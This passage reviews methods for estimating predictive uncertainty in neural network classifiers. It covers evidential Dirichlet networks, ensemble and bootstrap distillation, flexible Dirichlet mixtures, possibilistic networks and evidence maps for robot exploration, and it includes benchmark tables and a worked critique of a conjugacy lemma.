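Suppose 100 ordinary classifiers look at the same photograph and give "cat" an average probability of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their 100 lists of class probabilities are draws from a second-order distribution, which single labels never provide. An evidential network can learn to reproduce that distribution by minimising

−Σᵢ Σⱼ ln Dir(pⱼ(xᵢ); α(xᵢ))

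where pⱼ(xᵢ) is classifier j's list of probabilities for training input xᵢ. Apart from a constant, this is the forward KL divergence from the population's predictions to the network's Dirichlet. The best fit at an input satisfies

ψ(α_k) − ψ(S) = average of ln p_k over the classifiers

for every class. These K equations determine all K parameters, including S, and S rises when the classifiers agree more closely. After training, a prediction takes a single pass.

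Shen and colleagues compared three ways of producing the population. EnD² trains 100 networks on the same data from different random starts. S2D trains one network and runs it 100 times with random units switched off. Their own method, Bootstrap Distillation, trains each of 100 networks on a random 80% of the training images. The table compares all three with two standard evidential methods. OOD detection uses mutual information, and selective prediction uses the largest mean probability.

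| Method | OOD AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Selective AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Selective AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Distillation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 65.4% |
| EnD² | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 65.0% |
| S2D | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 61.0% |
| Belief Matching | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 54.3% |
| Fisher-EDL | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 55.9% |

On CIFAR-10, distillation has no clear lead. It does better at OOD detection on CIFAR-100, where EnD² averaged 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the best standard methods. Shen and colleagues report that Bootstrap Distillation also beat the standard methods on CIFAR-100. S2D averaged only 0.59, and it ranked distorted photographs as less uncertain than clean ones about two thirds of the time. These results suggest that S2D's use of random dropout in one network is a poor substitute for separate training runs.

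The more relevant test varies the amount of training data. The mutual information of Bootstrap Distillation fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the standard methods. This happens because the spread comes from disagreement among networks, which shrinks when they are trained on more data.

The fall doesn't show that the spread has the right size, and we have a reason to doubt that it does for Bootstrap Distillation. Two random 80% subsets of the same data share most of their examples, so they differ less than two fresh datasets would. For the coin with 300 heads in 400 tosses, the share of heads in random subsets of 320 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.011. Across fresh sets of 400 tosses, it would be about twice that, 0.022. Multiplying the variance by four would correct this for a coin. For a network, the random starting weights also contribute to the spread, so no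 single factor is right.

Using subsets does have an advantage, because the distillation loss only covers training images, and networks agree more about an image whose label they have all memorised than about a new one. With 80% subsets, each training image is left out for about 20 of the 100 networks, so some of the disagreement the student learns is disagreement about new images. In EnD², every network trains on every image. Neither method gives the student a target for foreign images, so its spread on those depends on how it generalises.

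Training the networks takes the most time. One ImageNet model in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues took roughly 3 hours to train, and even at that rate 100 networks would take about 300 hours. Shen and colleagues tried populations of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and larger ones gave better OOD detection, especially on CIFAR-100. They did not test the original populations alongside the distilled networks, so we can't tell from their results how much detection worsens when a Dirichlet replaces 100 separate predictions.

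### Fitting a Dirichlet to an ensemble's outputs

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, leave out the student network. They run an ensemble of ordinary classifiers on each new input and choose the Dirichlet whose means and variances match the outputs. For a class with mean m, the Dirichlet variance formula gives

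S = m(1 − m)/Var(p) − 1

In the cat example, S = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20, and with two classes the fitted distribution is Beta(14, 6). If more training data reduced the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01, S would rise to 2,099.

They are motivated by the fragility of evidential training. In one of their examples, with few images and many classes, the KL penalty was phased in too quickly, and the evidential network raised the evidence for every class equally. Its accuracy fell to chance while S kept growing, so its output indicated high certainty that all classes were equally likely. The expected calibration error was still low, because the network gave every class the same probability and its confidence therefore matched its chance-level accuracy.

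Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report that the total variance of the fitted Dirichlet works at least as well as evidential training for deciding which predictions to withhold. This result supports the ensemble more than the Dirichlet, since a distribution fitted to the ensemble's variance should rank inputs in much the same order as the variance alone. The method also loses the single forward pass that was the original reason for evidential networks.

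### Evidence stored in a map

The conjugate update needs no ensemble if a system can count the relevant observations. Mapping is a natural place to try this, because a robot can return to the same point many times. The robot could compute the update exactly by keeping three totals for each small cube of space: the number of distance readings, their sum and the sum of their squares.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HERE*, built a system that comes close to this. A robot explores a building and learns a radiance field, a function that describes the colour and geometry at every point. At each point the system predicts the distance to the nearest surface, with a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution for the uncertainty. It sets ν = 2α = n, so there is only one pseudo-count, and computes

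n_new = 1 + n(x)

where 1 is the prior's count. However, n(x) isn't a stored count of readings. It comes from a grid of adjustable numbers, one for every 10 centimetres, which the system trains by gradient descent along with the map. Lee and colleagues say that this prediction replaces the Bayesian update from observations.

The loss is an outer log loss with an entropy reward of weight γ. As with other losses of this form, the best n is near 1/γ, however many readings the robot has taken. Training on a point raises the evidence there, but towards a level that the designers chose.

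The grid does solve the problem of arbitrary evidence far from the training data, because each number in it affects only nearby points. Its initial values give n(x) of about 1 and stay the same wherever the robot has not looked. Low evidence therefore means that the system has hardly trained on that place.

The uncertainty measure was useful in simulated buildings. HERE reconstructed 93.5% of the surfaces in one collection of scenes to within 5 centimetres, compared with 90.3% for an earlier system called Naruto. With the same measure, a planner adapted from Naruto reached 92.7%, so about three quarters of the gain came from the measure rather than the new planner. Lee and colleagues did not compare the measure with a simple count of readings per cube, which would show whether the evidential output adds anything.

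A plain counter would understate the map's uncertainty because it would count repeated readings as independent observations. A camera that faces one wall for ten seconds at nine frames a second produces 90 readings, but they all share any error in the camera's position.

### A more flexible distribution

Yoon and Kim change the shape of the distribution. Their network outputs a flexible Dirichlet, which is a mixture of K ordinary ones:

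Σ w_k · Dir(p; α + τ·e_k)

All K components share the base parameters α. Component k has weight w_k and adds τ counts to class k, so its parameters are α + τe_k, where e_k has a one in position k and zeros elsewhere.

This can represent the two camps of models that defeated the ordinary Dirichlet, where half predict (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and half predict (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). Setting α = (10, 10, 10), τ = 170 and w = (½, ½, 0) gives

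½·Dir(180, 10, 10) + ½·Dir(10, 180, 10)

The components have exactly the right means. All the models agree on class 3, and its standard deviation is 0.015, compared with about 0.19 for the ordinary Dirichlet that matches class 1. Multiplying α and τ by ten reduces the 0.015 to 0.005.

Other limits remain. Writing S for the sum of the α_k plus τ, the covariance between two classes is

−m_j·m_k/(S + 1) − τ²·w_j·w_k/(S(S + 1))

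which is never positive. If "cat" and "dog" rise and fall together across the plausible models, the flexible Dirichlet can't express it either. A component can only raise one class at a time.

#### An error in the conjugacy lemma

Yoon and Kim describe the family as conjugate to class labels. Their lemma updates α by adding the observed counts and leaves w and τ unchanged. Bayes' rule for a mixture also changes the weights, because a label makes the components that predicted it more plausible. After a label j, the new weights are proportional to

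w_j·(α_j + τ) for component j

w_k·α_j for every other component k

In the example with two camps, one label of class 1 should move the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.95, 0.05), and a second to (0.997, 0.003). Under the lemma as printed, the weights stay at (0.5, 0.5) however many labels are observed.

The lemma also conflicts with the same paper's theorem that the family reduces to the ordinary Dirichlet when τ = 1 and each w_k is α_k divided by the sum of the α's. Under those conditions, the flat Beta(1, 1) has weights (½, ½). After one head, the ordinary update gives Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.667, but the lemma gives ½·Beta(3, 1) + ½·Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.625. The corrected weights, (⅔, ⅓), recover Beta(2, 1).

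The family is still conjugate with the correct weight update. Yoon and Kim rely on the lemma to interpret the network's output as a Bayesian posterior, so the mistake affects that interpretation. It doesn't affect their experiments, because the training loss doesn't use the update.

#### Where its width comes from

The training loss is the outer squared error plus a term that pulls w towards the label:

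E[Σ (y_k − p_k)²] + Σ (y_k − w_k)²

The loss has no penalty on total evidence, so, as with other unpenalised outer losses, the ideal output has no spread. In practice, any spread in the network's output must come from the length of training and from spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. Yoon and Kim use spectral normalisation partly to keep α down, and they list this reliance on external regularisation as one of the method's limitations.

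Yoon and Kim tested how epistemic uncertainty responds to more data by training on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Average epistemic uncertainty on test images fell steadily for the flexible Dirichlet, while two other evidential methods showed no consistent trend. But they measured epistemic uncertainty by the summed variance, which also falls when the mean prediction becomes more confident. For an ordinary Dirichlet over ten classes with S fixed at 100, raising the top class's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the summed variance by a factor of seven. More training data normally makes a classifier more confident on familiar images, so the measured uncertainty could fall without any change in total evidence. Mutual information, which Shen and colleagues used for the same kind of test, would have been more informative because in a Dirichlet it depends mostly on S.

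An ablation suggests that the new shape explains only part of the benchmark improvement. Yoon and Kim trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, then used clothing images as the foreign set. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.922 for the original evidential method and 0.998 for theirs. A version with w and τ fixed to make the output an ordinary Dirichlet scored 0.979, so three quarters of the gain came from other changes, such as the output function, the loss and spectral normalisation. An ordinary classifier's largest probability scored 0.981.

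Yoon and Kim also show a digit labelled 9 that looks like a 7. The flexible Dirichlet has separate peaks for the two classes, which they present as a better account of the ambiguity. Two peaks near the corners mean that the digit is either almost surely a 7 or almost surely a 9, but it is uncertain which. If people would split evenly between 7 and 9, the right answer is a single narrow peak at even odds. The more flexible family can describe both situations, but the loss does not favour the correct one.

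### Possibility in place of probability

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* that probability is unsuited to representing ignorance because probabilities must total one. Possibility theory instead gives each hypothesis a score between 0 and 1 and requires only that the highest score be 1. A score of 1 for every hypothesis represents complete ignorance.

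With no prior preference, the possibility of a hypothesis is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any hypothesis. The possibility that a coin is fair is 0.59 after 3 heads in 4 tosses and about 2 × 10⁻²³ after 300 heads in 400, so this measure responds to the amount of data.

For a network, Ni and colleagues start from the same definition:

1. Each setting of the weights gets a possibility according to how well it fits the whole training set.
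2. Each prediction p at an input x gets the highest possibility of any weights that produce it.
3. A second network learns to approximate this function of p, using a version of the Dirichlet rescaled so that its highest value is 1.

The second step would produce a meaningful target. If thousands of similar photographs all showed cats, any weights that classified the next one as a dog would probably fit the others badly, so "dog" would get a low possibility. But computing the target requires a separate search through the weights for every prediction at every input.

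To avoid the search, Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training example without affecting how well it fits the rest. The other examples then drop out of the calculation, and the possibility of p at an image labelled y is p_y, the likelihood of one label. The target is therefore the same whether the training set contains ten similar photographs or ten thousand. In effect, this treats the other examples as carrying no information about this one, but epistemic uncertainty depends on that information. Ni and colleagues do combine labels when two examples have identical inputs, but two photographs are almost never identical.

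The loss also has an optimum that doesn't depend on N, the number of examples. If two classes share the labels equally and the penalty's weight is 0.001, for example, the loss is lowest when each class's parameter is about 5.3. The penalty exempts evidence for the labelled class, as the original evidential loss does, so this evidence can grow without limit when the label never varies.

The benchmark results are nonetheless good. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for OOD detection. Ni and colleagues took the first two rows from Yoon and Kim's paper.

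| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential loss | 0.791 | 0.842 | 0.562 | 0.701 |
| Flexible Dirichlet | 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.754 | 0.806 |
| Possibilistic | 0.917 | 0.894 | 0.733 | 0.791 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.869 | 0.899 | 0.751 | 0.800 |
| Ensemble of possibilistic networks | 0.947 | 0.915 | 0.743 | 0.809 |

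Both single-network methods come close to an ordinary ensemble, and clearly beat it on CIFAR-10 with house numbers, which makes them attractive as detectors that need little compute. These scores depend only on how the inputs are ranked by uncertainty, so they can't show whether possibility theory has corrected the size of the uncertainty. Combining several possibilistic networks improved detection in all four columns, so disagreement between networks apparently carries information that a single network's output lacks.

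### Does a meaningful spread need several models?

Shen and colleagues argue that randomness in the model is unavoidable, because the spread is meaningful only if it comes from a procedure that could have produced different networks from the data. In their view, a single trained network has no distribution of predictions to report, so it has to be trained toward an arbitrary target.

The coin example shows that a meaningful spread doesn't require training many networks, since Beta(301, 101) comes from adding up counts. But the Beta is a distribution over models, because each value of p is a different model of the coin. A Gaussian process likewise computes its spread from a distribution over functions, without training many models. So the claim about model uncertainty holds only if the term means weighing the models that remain plausible given the data, rather than random training runs. For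 deep networks, nobody has a way to do this weighing directly without heavy computation.

Random training runs also need a justification. Jain and Bates (2025) offer one in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* by comparing ensembles with the bootstrap, which retrains a model on randomly reweighted copies of its data. They prove that the mutual information between bootstrap models approaches the Bayesian value as the number of data points n grows, and that both shrink in proportion to 1/n. For a coin with any bias, the leading term is 1/(2n), or 0.00125 nats after 400 tosses. The exact posterior gives nearly the same value.

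They then split the bootstrap's mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of examples. This required training an ensemble on each reweighted dataset, usually ten ensembles of ten networks. The table shows the data part and an ordinary ensemble's mutual information, both relative to the seed part.

| Task | Data part | Ordinary ensemble |
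|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

An ordinary ensemble therefore measures the seed part fairly well but leaves out the data part. Dividing the ensemble's value by the sum of both parts suggests that it captures between about 54% (skin lesions) and 78% (CIFAR-10) of the bootstrap total. Jain and Bates note that Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman reached a similar conclusion for regression in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025).

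Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an estimator that is correct in the limit. But the theorem assumes that the data single out one best setting of the weights and that training finds it, assumptions that Jain and Bates acknowledge are doubtful for deep networks. If they held, the whole spread would come from the data and none from the seed. In the experiments the seed matters most, so these networks are far from the situation in which the bootstrap is provably correct.

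Another assumption is that the true probabilities lie within the reach of the model, which rules out bias. The squared error of a prediction, averaged over retraining and leaving out noise in the outcome, is

(variance across retrained models) + (bias)²

The spread across a population of models measures only the variance in their predictions. Suppose the true curve is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every model in the population is a straight line. The best line is flat at a height of 1/3. With 10,000 training points, the fitted lines predict about 0.333 at x = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.003, but the true value is 0. The error is about a hundred times the spread. A million points would shrink the spread to 0.0003 without reducing the error.

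Neural networks can fit such a curve where they have data, so their bias there is usually much smaller, but far from the data they may still all make the same mistake. Distillation can't correct that mistake, because the student learns both the mistake and the population's agreement on it.
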